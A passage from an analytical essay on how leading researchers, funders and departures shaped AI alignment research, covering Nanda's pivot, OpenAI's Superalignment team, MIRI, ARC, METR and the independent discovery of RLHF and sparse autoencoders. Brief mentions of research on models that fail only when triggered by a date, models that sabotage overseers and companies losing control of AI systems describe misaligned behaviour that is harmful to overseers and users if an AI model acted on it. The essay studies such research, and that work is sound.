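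In the replies, Hendrycks thanked Nanda for changing course openly, since "most people pivot quietly", and told the community to reflect on its "genius worship culture", naming Olah. Another commenter worried that researchers were abandoning fundamental science for small gains, and that newcomers would never learn what the previous generation had been trying to achieve. Others answered that most progress comes from small gains and that many researchers never believed alignment required a deep theory of intelligence.

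The projects offered to newcomers changed afterwards, but there is little evidence on whether the topics they worked on did. For summer 2026, Nanda advertised a pragmatic stream and Conmy one that tests interpretability techniques on safety problems, so their fellows probably worked on such things. This shows how much mentors control the choice of projects, though fellows who dislike the approach can apply elsewhere. Beyond these streams, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, which criticizes the new approach, mentions seeing the view "more of lately". There is no later figure to compare with the 2025 review's estimate of how many people were working this way. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field, still found distinct approaches even among people who study interpretability for safety reasons, so Nanda's post had not persuaded everyone within a year.

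### What new technology might explain

Olah, Nanda and their funders may have had little to do with this history. Companies began selling powerful language models that nobody understood, researchers could run cheap experiments on them, and the companies needed to know whether the models were safe. Khanbayov and Kurban favour this kind of explanation, arguing that the pressure to understand language models grows as the models become larger and more consequential.

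Their data only partly fit this argument. Papers with a language-model keyword rose almost fourfold, from 944 in 2023 to 3,720 in 2025. Papers on mechanistic interpretability rose nearly eightfold, to 100, going from 1.4 to 2.7 for every 100 papers on language models. If they had grown only as fast as language-model papers, there would have been about 51 in 2025. Leaders, grants and training might account for the other 49, but so might the relabelling of existing work, better methods, or growing worry about what the models could do.

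Other topics grew just as fast without anyone like Olah. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of papers on mechanistic interpretability rose 3.7-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for retrieval-augmented generation, which lets a model look things up before answering, and 4.3-fold for models that act as agents. Retrieval and agents have obvious commercial demand, so the comparison shows that a topic can grow this fast without charitable funders concerned about AI risk. It doesn't show that such growth is normal, because Khanbayov and Kurban picked these topics for their rapid growth.

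The NLP researchers are stronger evidence because they were mostly outside Olah's community and still arrived at many of the same methods. Interest in their work grew as language models improved. Even Olah, who named the agenda, was following the technology when his group switched from image models to language models in 2021. Without him, people would almost certainly still be studying the insides of language models today, though they might have less money, draw more on linguistics and worry less about catastrophe.

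The small amount of theoretical work also suggests that newcomers don't simply adopt the interests of whoever inspired them. Eliezer Yudkowsky probably brought more people into alignment than anyone else, and his institute worked on mathematical theories of agency, but theory accounted for only about 8% of the outputs in the 2025 review. The people he inspired mostly went to work on language models, which exist and which they can test. Training programmes may reinforce this, since a newcomer with 12 weeks can finish an experiment more easily than a theory.

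But influential people also turned away from theory. According to a commenter on Nanda's post, Yudkowsky and several others stopped believing that a fundamental science of intelligence was achievable. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, judged most work on the foundations of agency to be below its funding bar, according to the forum post *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*. Any one of these factors could have reduced the amount of theoretical work, and they also affect each other. For example, a funder that sees language models improving every few months may think less of mathematics that doesn't address them.

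Nobody has measured how much of alignment's direction comes from technology. Khanbayov and Kurban say that their data can't establish what caused the growth in AI papers, and *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) says it is assuming a link between deep learning and the rise in safety papers since 2016. Technology is probably why most alignment researchers study language models. It explains less well why so many of them spent 2024 on sparse autoencoders when other methods were available and some worked better. A few individuals seem to have had a good deal of influence over such specific choices.

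### How to tell the explanations apart

A public change of mind, such as Nanda's, makes it possible to test a researcher's influence on others' work. A difference-in-differences study could test whether his earlier fellows' projects changed more afterward than those of similar researchers with no connection to him. The shares of pragmatic projects below are invented.

| | 2024 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
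| Nanda's earlier fellows | 20% | 55% | +35 points |
| Unconnected researchers | 20% | 45% | +25 points |

In this example, a personal connection to Nanda accounts for 10 of the 35 points. The other 25 come from things that reached everyone, including new models and Nanda's post. To separate the effect of the models from that of the post, the researcher would need people who never saw the post, perhaps academics who publish at NLP conferences and don't read the forums. If they moved just as far, technology would be a better explanation than the post. The comparison should start in 2024, because the team announced its doubts about sparse autoencoders in March 2025. It should also leave out anyone who became Nanda's fellow after the change, because they may have chosen him for his new views.

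MATS has data on how applicants ranked the streams and how mentors ranked the applicants, which could be used to separate a mentor's influence from applicants' choice of mentor. Among applicants who wanted the same mentor and whom that mentor rated about equally, some got a place and others went to a different stream. If the two groups' topics still differed two years later, the mentor would be a likely reason. Grant applicants who fell just above and just below a funder's cutoff could be compared in a similar way, if the funder keeps its scores.

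A study of any one person's influence would have a small sample. Even if each of Nanda's roughly 60 fellows had a good match among unconnected researchers, a 10-point gap could easily arise by chance. A convincing study would have to combine data on many mentors who changed their minds in public, but most researchers who change direction don't announce it.

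## What happened when leading alignment researchers left

Prominent alignment researchers who leave a job usually take another in the same field. This makes the effects of a departure hard to trace, because the researcher's agenda can continue at the old organisation, the new one, both or neither. The departures since 2020 differ in where the agenda continued, if at all, and in what happened to colleagues and people just entering the field.

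### The group that founded Anthropic

Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020, and Olah and several others left around the same time to found Anthropic with him. MIRI later described this as an exodus "in the wake of concerns about OpenAI's commitment to solving the alignment problem". According to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI since 2017. He left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) instead of joining Anthropic.

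Christiano and Amodei, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on RLHF, had left OpenAI, but work on the method continued there. Leike, another co-author, had just arrived from DeepMind. In early 2022 OpenAI's alignment team used RLHF to train a version of GPT-3 to follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Anthropic published its own RLHF-trained assistant a few months later, so two companies were now pursuing an agenda that had belonged mainly to one. OpenAI had a commercial reason to continue, since customers wanted models that followed instructions.

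Interpretability research moved to Anthropic more completely. Anthropic published its first major study of how language models work internally in December 2021. Some of Olah's collaborators, including Nick Cammarata, stayed at OpenAI, but OpenAI's next prominent interpretability result on language models came in May 2023, when its researchers had GPT-4 write explanations of the neurons in an older model. Losing Olah may explain the gap of about two years, though OpenAI may also have been less interested in a topic that did not yet improve its products.

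When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, they could not take its models or chips with them. They raised $124 million in their first funding round and trained their own models. Very few researchers who leave a company could do the same.

### The end of the Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, and gave it four years to find ways of controlling systems far more capable than people. Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist. Both resigned within days of each other in May 2024. According to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), OpenAI told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company.

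Kahn's half-dozen sources all said the team never received anything close to 20%. One said nobody had explained how to calculate the figure. The promise covered four years, so it could have meant 20% each year, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% at first and most of it at the end. It also applied only to computing power secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total had doubled every year, for example, a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been 10% of the total after one year, 5% after two and 2.5% after three.

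In practice, the team relied on the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between reviews. Five sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023. That month Sutskever, who sat on the board, voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman. Altman was back within days, but Sutskever never returned to work and stopped directing the team. The sources said he had been its only member with enough standing in the company to win arguments about computing power. One source disagreed about the timing and said the team had been short of chips from the beginning.

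If most of the sources are right, the team lost Sutskever's influence six months before he resigned. Dating the loss from May 2024 makes it look as if the team ran short of computing power before it lost its leaders, which might suggest that their departure played no part in the shortage.

The team's best-known paper appeared in December 2023. People may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. To imitate this, the researchers had a model about as capable as GPT-2 label the training examples for GPT-4. GPT-4 did much better than its weak supervisor. With an extra training term that reinforced its own confident answers, it came close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks. One of Kahn's sources said that the lack of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

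OpenAI published several more papers by team members in June and July 2024. One broke GPT-4's internal activity into 16 million features, and another trained a model to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. Leike co-wrote both, so these papers mostly show what the team had finished before it closed. Work from 2025 is better evidence that part of the agenda continued. At least three of the 12 people who wrote the December 2023 paper were still publishing alignment research at OpenAI that year: Bowen Baker on monitoring models' written reasoning, Leo Gao on interpretability, and Manas Joglekar on training models to admit misbehaviour.

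Many of their colleagues had left by then. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Dissolves Its Existential AI Risk Team* (2024) reported that John Schulman, another co-founder, was the new head of research on long-term risks, but he resigned in August. That month Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI until April, told Goldman (2024) in *Exodus at OpenAI* that about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of very advanced AI remained. He said some of them had joined teams where they could work on similar projects. Kokotajlo is a critic of the company, and his count covers more than the Superalignment team.

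Leike went to Anthropic within two weeks. He said his new team would work on scalable oversight, training strong models with weak supervisors, and automating alignment research, which was roughly the Superalignment programme. Schulman also joined Anthropic, as did Collin Burns and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who co-wrote the December 2023 paper. In 2026 Anthropic was still working on automation. It was studying whether AI systems could find fixes for alignment failures, partly because public benchmarks can measure whether such fixes work. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which published no research in its first year, so other researchers couldn't build on his work there.

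Newcomers lost a source of support at OpenAI. Five months before it closed, the Superalignment team had announced $10 million in grants for academics, students and non-profits. OpenAI did not start its Safety Fellowship for outside researchers until April 2026, according to The Next Web. In the meantime, people who wanted to work on Leike's agenda could apply to Anthropic.

### The end of the Mission Alignment team

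In February 2026 OpenAI closed another team with "alignment" in its name, Mission Alignment. OpenAI had created the team in September 2024 to promote the company's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. "Alignment" here meant keeping the company in line with that mission, which is a different problem from making a model do what people intend. The Next Web nevertheless describes the team as Superalignment's successor, and TechCrunch called its leader, Joshua Achiam, the former head of OpenAI's "Alignment team".

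The closure is therefore weak evidence about alignment research. OpenAI moved the team's six or seven other members to different parts of the company, and Achiam stayed on as "chief futurist", studying how advanced AI will change the world. Mia Glaese led technical alignment work throughout. In July 2026, after Johannes Heidecke announced that he was leaving as head of safety systems, OpenAI put its safety teams under her as well, WIRED reported. The number of closed teams is a poor measure of lost research because it gives Mission Alignment the same weight as Superalignment.

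### MIRI's turn to advocacy

MIRI's researchers left, but its leaders stayed. MIRI announced in its strategy update for 2024 that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Its leaders had come to think alignment research would not succeed in time, and politicians and the public had taken the danger of extinction more seriously than the leaders expected. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described public communication and policy change as the organization's new top priority.

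MIRI's research had been in trouble for years before the 2024 change. In December 2020 Nate Soares, one of MIRI's leaders, wrote that a research programme begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. The announcement of the 2024 change included a dissent from one person at MIRI, who argued that the organisation was better placed to contribute through research than through public campaigning.

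In June 2024, MIRI said it was parting ways with its Agent Foundations team, which developed mathematical theories of how reasoning systems behave. Yudkowsky and Soares had set up the team and protected it, but they no longer expected results soon enough. MIRI had considered redirecting the team's work, or hosting it as an independent group funded by its own donations, and decided against both. MIRI expected to end the year with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, so it wasn't short of money (MIRI 2024).

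Abram Demski, a member of the team, described the consequences that summer in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*. He had been unemployed for more than a month. The discussions that led to the closure had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and then he had to apply for grants and jobs. He asked readers to support him through Patreon, a website for small regular payments. Colleagues inside and outside MIRI had told him to keep doing the same research, and he did. Arb Research listed him as the only person on his agenda in 2025, partly because the team had broken up.

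The team began to regroup about two years after the closure. Gillen announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that he, Demski, Scott Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni would continue research "in the spirit of the MIRI Agent Foundations team". Resolution is a new organisation, originally called Sequent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute, founded it with colleagues from there and researchers from Timaeus, a non-profit that studies how neural networks learn.

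Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much computing power the organisation needs. Agent foundations is only one part of what Resolution does, so the grant doesn't show that Coefficient now thinks better of that work. When the team left MIRI, one reader predicted that it might find money more easily from donors who disliked MIRI's politics. The prediction seems to have been right, though it took two years to come true.

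Newcomers had few places to go in the meantime, although Demski took on fellows through MATS. Gillen's team plans to hire experienced researchers before interns and junior researchers. Resolution as a whole does not currently plan to train people who need substantial mentoring, and it admits that this could reduce their opportunities. Another reader had warned MIRI that its change of strategy would put people off technical research, but nobody has measured whether it did.

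### The Alignment Research Center without its founder

In April 2024 the US government appointed Christiano head of AI safety at its AI Safety Institute. Jacob Hilton led ARC's research while Christiano was in government. ARC had already paused hiring in January, so Christiano's departure was probably not the only reason it stayed small.

ARC tries to explain what a neural network does well enough to predict its behaviour without running it. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, applied this to rare failures, such as a model that behaves well until it notices that the year is 2032. Suppose that a model fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests would then produce, on average,

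1,000,000 × 0.000000001 = 0.001 failures

The tests would almost certainly miss the problem. Hilton's team tried to estimate such probabilities from the internals of small language models with one to four layers.

Work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) seems to have sped up while Christiano was away. A researcher who first came to ARC as an intern in 2022 wrote that its progress in 2025 was the fastest they had seen there. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from mid-2026, describes an agenda that had developed a good deal over the previous 15 months. The agenda's new central idea is that calculating a network's average output from its internals should be at least as accurate as running the network on random inputs, for the same amount of computing. Much of what ARC now considered central was missing from Hilton's earlier overview of the agenda.

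These judgements come from people inside the organisation, who have reason to be enthusiastic. Christiano was also never completely absent, since he co-authored some of the work. But he was giving ARC much less of his time, and work on the agenda still produced ideas that changed its direction.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also brought in outsiders. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes a two-week stay by a visitor who had been curious about ARC since it opened. Mike Winer, a physicist who had also come from another field, invited the visitor. ARC later ran a public contest to improve its methods for estimating the behaviour of simple networks, and entrants did not need access to a company's models.

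By August 2026 Christiano had returned to ARC as executive director, with Hilton as vice president of research. Christiano wrote in *Returning to ARC* that he would spend most of the next six months on ARC's agenda and that the organization would probably grow rapidly. If it does, that will be some evidence of what he adds, but money for alignment theory has also become much easier to find.

### Two moves to METR

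In September 2026, news came that Joe Benton of Anthropic and Josh Engels of Google DeepMind were moving to METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems and began as part of ARC. Benton was the lead author of a 2024 paper on whether models could sabotage the people overseeing them. Engels worked on how the later stages of training change models and on stress-testing their alignment, according to MATS's *Joshua Engels (Josh)*. He also co-wrote the post by Nanda's team on pragmatic interpretability.

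In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton argued that competition makes every leading company invest too little in safety. He also thought governments would not act while outsiders couldn't see what was happening inside the companies. He wrote that an AI company could lose control of its systems "without the public ever knowing", and he hoped to show that independent checks are possible. His reasons for leaving had little to do with his research agenda.

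Hubinger, who had managed Benton, stayed at Anthropic, as did Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that both publicly supported the warnings of Jacob Coxon, who had resigned that same week. People who share a departing researcher's fears may still keep their jobs, so one resignation need not lead to many more.

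Benton left Anthropic only at the end of August 2026, so it is too early to tell whether the old teams will drop any work or where newcomers will go. The two men moved to an organisation with a different purpose, which may mean less research on aligning models and more on measuring their dangers.

### How the cases compare

| Departure | Agenda at the old organisation | Agenda elsewhere | Colleagues | Newcomers |
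|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2020–21 | RLHF continued, interpretability shrank for a time | Continued at Anthropic | Some left together, others stayed | Could join either company |
| Superalignment, 2024 | Parts continued in other teams | Much of it moved to Anthropic | OpenAI moved about 25 to other teams, and several then left | Lost a source of grants, but could apply to Anthropic |
| Mission Alignment, 2026 | Had little technical research to continue | No sign of a move | Moved to other teams | No known effect |
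| MIRI, 2024 | Ended | Individuals continued it, then regrouped at Resolution | Left to look for work | Few places for about two years |
| ARC, 2024–26 | Continued and changed | Christiano did other work in government | Stayed, with Hilton in charge | Came as visitors and through a contest |
| Benton and Engels, 2026 | Too early to tell | Turned to evaluation at METR | Hubinger and others stayed | Too early to tell |

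No published agenda disappeared when its leader left. Someone at the old organisation continued it, the leader took it elsewhere, or both, as happened with RLHF, interpretability and parts of Superalignment's programme. This is unsurprising in a field where researchers publish quickly and change employers often, because ideas are easy to copy and the person who had them is usually still available to explain them.

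MIRI's research programme of 2017 to 2020 is the best candidate for a lost idea. MIRI kept most of its results private, so when its leaders lost hope, few outsiders knew enough to judge the work or take it up. Demski, writing about MIRI more generally, said that secrecy had left him feeling burned out and that he thought it slowed research significantly by cutting off feedback. The programme may have deserved to fail, but if it contained something useful, secrecy made the loss worse than any resignation would have.

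### Losing a person and losing access

A leader gives a team ideas, but may also get it computing time, permission to study unreleased models and support from senior managers. When the leader leaves, the team can lose any one of these and keep the rest. ARC's researchers still made progress while its founder was mostly away for two years, because they needed little beyond mathematics and small networks. Superalignment couldn't get the chips for its bigger experiments, even though it had dozens of capable people and one of its two leaders was at work until the last week.

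A successor to Sutskever who wanted to continue Superalignment's long-term work would therefore have needed both good ideas about alignment and the ability to persuade OpenAI's leaders. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, had said they wanted to put more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical approaches to future ones. Schulman was a co-founder of OpenAI and presumably had some standing there, but he left after three months, and it is unclear whether he could have won the arguments that Leike lost.

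MIRI's theorists lost the same kind of support, although nobody had resigned first. Yudkowsky and Soares had protected the team, and within months of their changing their minds, it lost its salaries and its place at MIRI. The theorists could carry on because they didn't need special models or much computing power, but they worked more slowly and spent a lot of time looking for money. If executives similarly changed their minds about a team that studies their company's unreleased models, its work could stop the same day.

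Most people who leave a big AI company keep working with advanced models. Fortune (2026) published figures from the data firm Zeki on researchers and senior engineers who had left Google DeepMind in the previous 12 months. Of these, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. In total, 60% went to these three rivals, which train their own large models. The figures cover the whole company, and alignment researchers may behave differently, but on these numbers Benton and Engels's move to a non-profit was unusual.

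Researchers outside the companies may find it harder to get access to the most advanced models in future. Resolution expects some of these models to stay unavailable to the public for long periods, and thinks AI companies may refuse to share them with organisations that have poor security, or sometimes be unable to share them at all. Its grant will pay for a lot of computing power, but the organisation has ruled out large training runs. Money can therefore replace only some of what a researcher gives up by leaving a company.

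Some researchers give up that access on purpose. Resolution's founders considered joining an AI company, which would have solved several of their problems. They stayed independent partly so they could speak out if they found alignment was too difficult, and partly because they think safety research in the companies has narrowed to too few approaches. Benton also left his position at a company to argue that outsiders should be able to see more.

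Christiano has gained some influence over OpenAI without working there, through his seats on its nonprofit's board and safety committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was also joining the company's board, but according to the nonprofit he will be a non-voting observer. But the committee oversees safety across all of OpenAI. If a research team there ran short of computing power again, he might be able to help it more from the committee than as a member of the team, and a count of papers or staff would not include that help.

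### Why the cases can't settle the question

Six cases are too few to show a reliable pattern, and they aren't independent. Leike was at OpenAI when the first group left, co-led Superalignment and then joined the company that group had founded. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, founded the organisation that METR came from and now sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. The apparent examples of an agenda surviving may partly reflect one small network of people hiring each other.

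There is also no control group. The natural comparison for OpenAI's alignment researchers after May 2024 would be Anthropic's, who worked on similar problems at a similar company. But Anthropic hired some of the people OpenAI lost. Suppose that four researchers moved from one to the other and nothing else changed. Difference-in-differences would give

(−4) − (+4) = −8

The method would give OpenAI's loss as eight researchers, twice the real number, and the field as a whole would have lost nobody.

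Between the start and end of Superalignment, OpenAI's board fired and rehired the chief executive, the company turned further towards products, and competition for chips grew. Any of these might have left the team short of computing power even if Sutskever had kept his influence. The source who said the shortage was there from the beginning may have been describing the effect of these pressures. At MIRI, the rapid progress of language models made its leaders doubt that theory could be ready in time, and also made other funders and students less interested in theoretical work.

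In two of the cases, the agenda was failing before anyone left. Leike resigned after months of struggling for computing power, and MIRI's leaders had been losing hope in their research since at least 2020. The departures may therefore explain little of what happened to those agendas afterwards. ARC's case shows the effect of a departure most clearly, because Christiano left for a government post and not because his agenda had stalled. His departure also seems to have done the least harm.

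The accounts are one-sided. Most of what outsiders know about Superalignment comes from people who had left or who spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees risked losing valuable shares if they criticised the company. Successful moves also attract more attention than failures. Gillen's announcement showed that MIRI's theorists had regrouped, but a junior researcher who dropped an unpublished project and left the field when a team closed would probably not have announced it.

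## Whether a leading researcher can be replaced, by people or by AI agents

If two people who don't know about each other solve the same problem at about the same time, the field probably didn't need either one in particular. Such cases in the history of science are evidence about what a field would look like if a leading figure had never worked in it. The departures from AI companies and non-profits don't show this for alignment research.

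### Discoveries made more than once

The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "multiples" for discoveries that several people make independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 examples in 1922. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) described the usual explanation, that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough scientists are paying attention to the problem. He noted that this explanation was itself a multiple, reached independently by historians, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists.

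Merton had gone further in 1961, claiming that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, who left unpublished many discoveries that other scientists later made independently. His case comes close to showing what happens when a field loses a leading scientist's work, and the wait for others to repeat it can be long. Cavendish found in 1781 that electric current is proportional to voltage, but the law wasn't published until Georg Ohm did so in 1827.

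Merton also saw the limits of the argument. Historians know who made a discovery but rarely how many others tried and failed, so they can't tell how many people a field needs before a discovery becomes likely. He warned that if funders cut the number of people working on a problem to one or two, the solution may no longer be inevitable, at least for some time. He thought that others would eventually make all of a great scientist's discoveries, but that it would take a considerable number of people. A field of a few hundred may not have that many available.

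Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, looked for multiples in a database of more than 40 million articles. They used the disruption index, which measures how far a paper has replaced the work it cites:

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, Nⱼ the number that cite both, and Nₖ the number that cite only its references. A paper scores close to 1 if nearly all of these later papers cite it and none of its references. Li and colleagues took 12,564 papers with a high score and at least 100 citations, and grouped those with the same most-cited reference, reasoning that the papers in each group had replaced the same older work. They concluded that breakthroughs are usually made more than once and are inevitable under the right conditions.

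Their method doesn't establish that the discoveries were independent. For example, they describe Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling as independently proposing DNA's double helix, but Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's data before publishing their model. Their example of Alonzo Church and Alan Turing is better, because the two did reach their results separately.

The index can also miss real multiples, as Kim, Kojaku and Ahn point out in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025). Suppose two papers report the same discovery, and 100 later papers cite both of them and nothing older. Each of the two scores (100 − 0) ÷ 100 = 1. If the first paper also cites the second, the first paper's score falls to (0 − 100) ÷ 100 = −1, because all 100 later papers now cite one of its references as well. Kim and colleagues compared the index with their own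 measure, which uses the whole citation network. The ten papers on which the two measures differed most all involved simultaneous discoveries or a single discovery split between two papers.

Researchers therefore often make the same discovery independently, but nobody has a reliable estimate of what share of discoveries are made this way. Counting these cases also doesn't show how long a field would have waited for someone else to make the discovery if the first person hadn't.

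### A few great scientists or many ordinary ones

A related dispute is about whose work science builds on. The philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that experimental science had progressed largely through the work of "astoundingly mediocre" men. Sociologists call this view the "Ortega hypothesis", although Ortega himself gave the leading role to geniuses. The opposing "Newton hypothesis" is that a small elite builds mostly on the work of an earlier elite.

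Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested the Ortega hypothesis in physics. According to Nintil's *Newton hypothesis*, they took the most cited paper by each of 84 physicists and checked whose work it cited. They concluded in *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972) that later discoveries rest on the work of relatively few physicists, and that even minor papers draw disproportionately on eminent scientists. The Spectator (1972) reported their finding that 47% of the papers published in the journal *Physical Review* in 1962 received at most one citation in the 1966 index. That index covers a single year, so some of those papers may have been useful earlier or later. Authors also cite famous people to flatter them or to make their own work look more authoritative.

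Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, repeated the test on about 870,000 papers from 2003. In all four broad fields they studied, papers in the top 1% by citations were more likely than other papers to cite earlier work in the top 1%. The result hardly changed when they counted only references to papers from 2002, which were too recent to be famous, so it is less likely that authors were simply copying well-known references. The pattern was strong in the life and health sciences but weaker in the physical sciences, which included computer science and so would probably include alignment.

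Bornmann and colleagues suggest giving more of the available money to scientists who have already written highly cited papers, but their findings don't fully support this. The top papers also cited a good deal of middling work, and the researchers admit they can't tell whether anyone could have written the top papers without it. Reference lists leave out most technical help, which in alignment would include writing the code for training models and collecting human judgements.

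Citation studies also can't show whether anyone else could have done the elite's work. Physicists cited Higgs heavily for a mechanism that five other people published in the same year. Finding out whether alignment's leaders were replaceable requires checking who else was close to reaching particular ideas of theirs.

### How soon others would have developed RLHF

Christiano started writing about RLHF in 2015. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he recalls that before 2017 most of the machine learning researchers he spoke to, and many people in alignment, thought it impractical to train AI systems on expensive human judgements. He considered using simulated judgements for the first project at OpenAI, but Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that real ones would be more convincing.

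Applying the method to language models took several more people. In mid-2017, Alec Radford helped Christiano build a prototype, but it did not look good enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI that year and in 2018 started a larger team, which finished its first project in 2019. Christiano took over when Irving left for DeepMind, and Leike took over when Christiano left. The work continued through two changes of leader in about three years, so once it was under way at OpenAI, it did not depend on any one of the three.

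It is harder to say whether RLHF would have started without the researchers who first developed it. Christiano argued that other people would have developed it once it mattered commercially. He also thought that training a model on examples of good answers worked nearly as well. He was responding to critics who thought RLHF had done harm by making AI products more profitable and so speeding up the race to build powerful systems.

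One critic replied that RLHF was the main difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that no other company focused on making AI more capable had set it up in the meantime, except Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI. The critic overlooked DeepMind, which published an RLHF-trained assistant called Sparrow two months before ChatGPT came out. But Irving co-wrote the Sparrow paper, so DeepMind's work was not independent of OpenAI's either. Christiano had named John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, as someone who would have done the work anyway. The critic objected that Schulman, too, was motivated by safety.

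The two also disagreed about how good the alternatives to RLHF were. OpenAI had trained one version of its model on highly rated examples and the next with RLHF, and Christiano thought the improvement was real but modest. The critic cited Microsoft's first Bing chatbot, which threatened some of its users, as an example of what happens without RLHF. But the critic was guessing about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot, and another commenter thought poor training data was a more likely cause.

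Someone else in the discussion argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had made no difference, good or bad. Christiano answered that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that most science and engineering has mainly this kind of effect. If he is right, a researcher contributes mostly by saving time, and the value of that contribution depends on what other people do with the time. Christiano thinks having RLHF early let researchers start on harder problems, such as scalable oversight.

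Christiano has a personal stake in the question, because if he was easy to replace, he deserves less blame for speeding up AI but also less credit for making it safer. He guessed that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He also estimated that AI progress would have been delayed by 1 to 4 weeks if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, while the critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks. These figures are guesses, and most of ChatGPT's effect came from the product as a whole, not from RLHF alone.

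The component techniques of RLHF were available by 2017, and companies had an obvious reason to want it once they began selling language models in 2020. Without Christiano and his colleagues, it seems more likely that RLHF would have arrived a year or two later than ten years later. But nearly everyone who made it work on large models before 2023 had worked with the same few people at OpenAI and DeepMind, so there is no fully independent discovery to confirm this.

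### Two papers on sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders look more like one of Merton's multiples, discoveries that separate groups make independently at about the same time. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues published the method in September 2023, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published their version in early October, in *Towards Monosemanticity*.

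Both groups were trying to solve the problem that a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, perhaps because the model has learned more features than it has neurons and stores them in overlapping combinations. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild the model's internal activity from a long list of possible features, with a penalty for using many of them at once, which pushes it towards features that each stand for one thing, such as apostrophes.

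The groups made different technical choices. Cunningham's team studied the main stream of information that passes between a model's layers, in two publicly available models. Anthropic studied the neurons inside a layer of a very small model. If x is the model's activity, W and V are tables of learned weights, b and c are learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, the two reconstructions were:

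Cunningham's team: Wᵀ · ReLU(Wx + b)

Anthropic: Vᵀ · ReLU(Wx + b) + c

Cunningham's team used the same table to detect features and to rebuild the activity from them, while Anthropic used separate tables. Differences like these suggest that neither group copied the other's design. One of Cunningham's co-authors wrote in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* that he believed both teams were pleasantly surprised to learn of each other's work.

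The two groups had not started independently, though. According to the same post, both followed an interim report in which Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and a third researcher tried sparse autoencoders on this problem, although the co-author did not know how directly it had inspired Anthropic. Sharkey also co-wrote the Cunningham paper. Cunningham and colleagues, who published first, took their account of overlapping features from a 2022 paper by Anthropic researchers, including Olah.

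How replaceable Anthropic was therefore depends on which of its contributions we consider. Researchers would still have had the method without its October paper, but fewer people might have been looking for it without the 2022 paper. A commenter on the comparison post concluded that no single team was critical any more and that slowing this research would require stopping every team. That was probably true by late 2023, but it is little evidence of who was critical two years earlier.

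The basic technique is also much older than either paper. Neuroscientists used sparse coding to study vision in the 1990s, and Anthropic's summary of *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) credits earlier work in neuroscience, machine learning and statistics. Cunningham and colleagues say their approach is similar to that of Yun and others, who applied sparse coding to a language model in 2021. The alignment community could have adopted the method two years before it did.

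This fits the NLP researchers' complaint about repeated work. According to Transformer, they blame it on newcomers who "don't meaningfully engage" with mainstream academic venues. If the complaint is fair, the people who rediscovered those methods were replaceable as inventors, because someone had already invented them. But Merton argued that a second discovery can still be useful, since the first may go unnoticed and researchers are more likely to hear about a finding that several people report. Yun's paper was available to everyone in 2021, but alignment researchers adopted sparse coding only after people they followed had written about it, so Olah and his colleagues may have contributed more by drawing attention to methods than by inventing them.

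### Why more researchers may not mean faster progress

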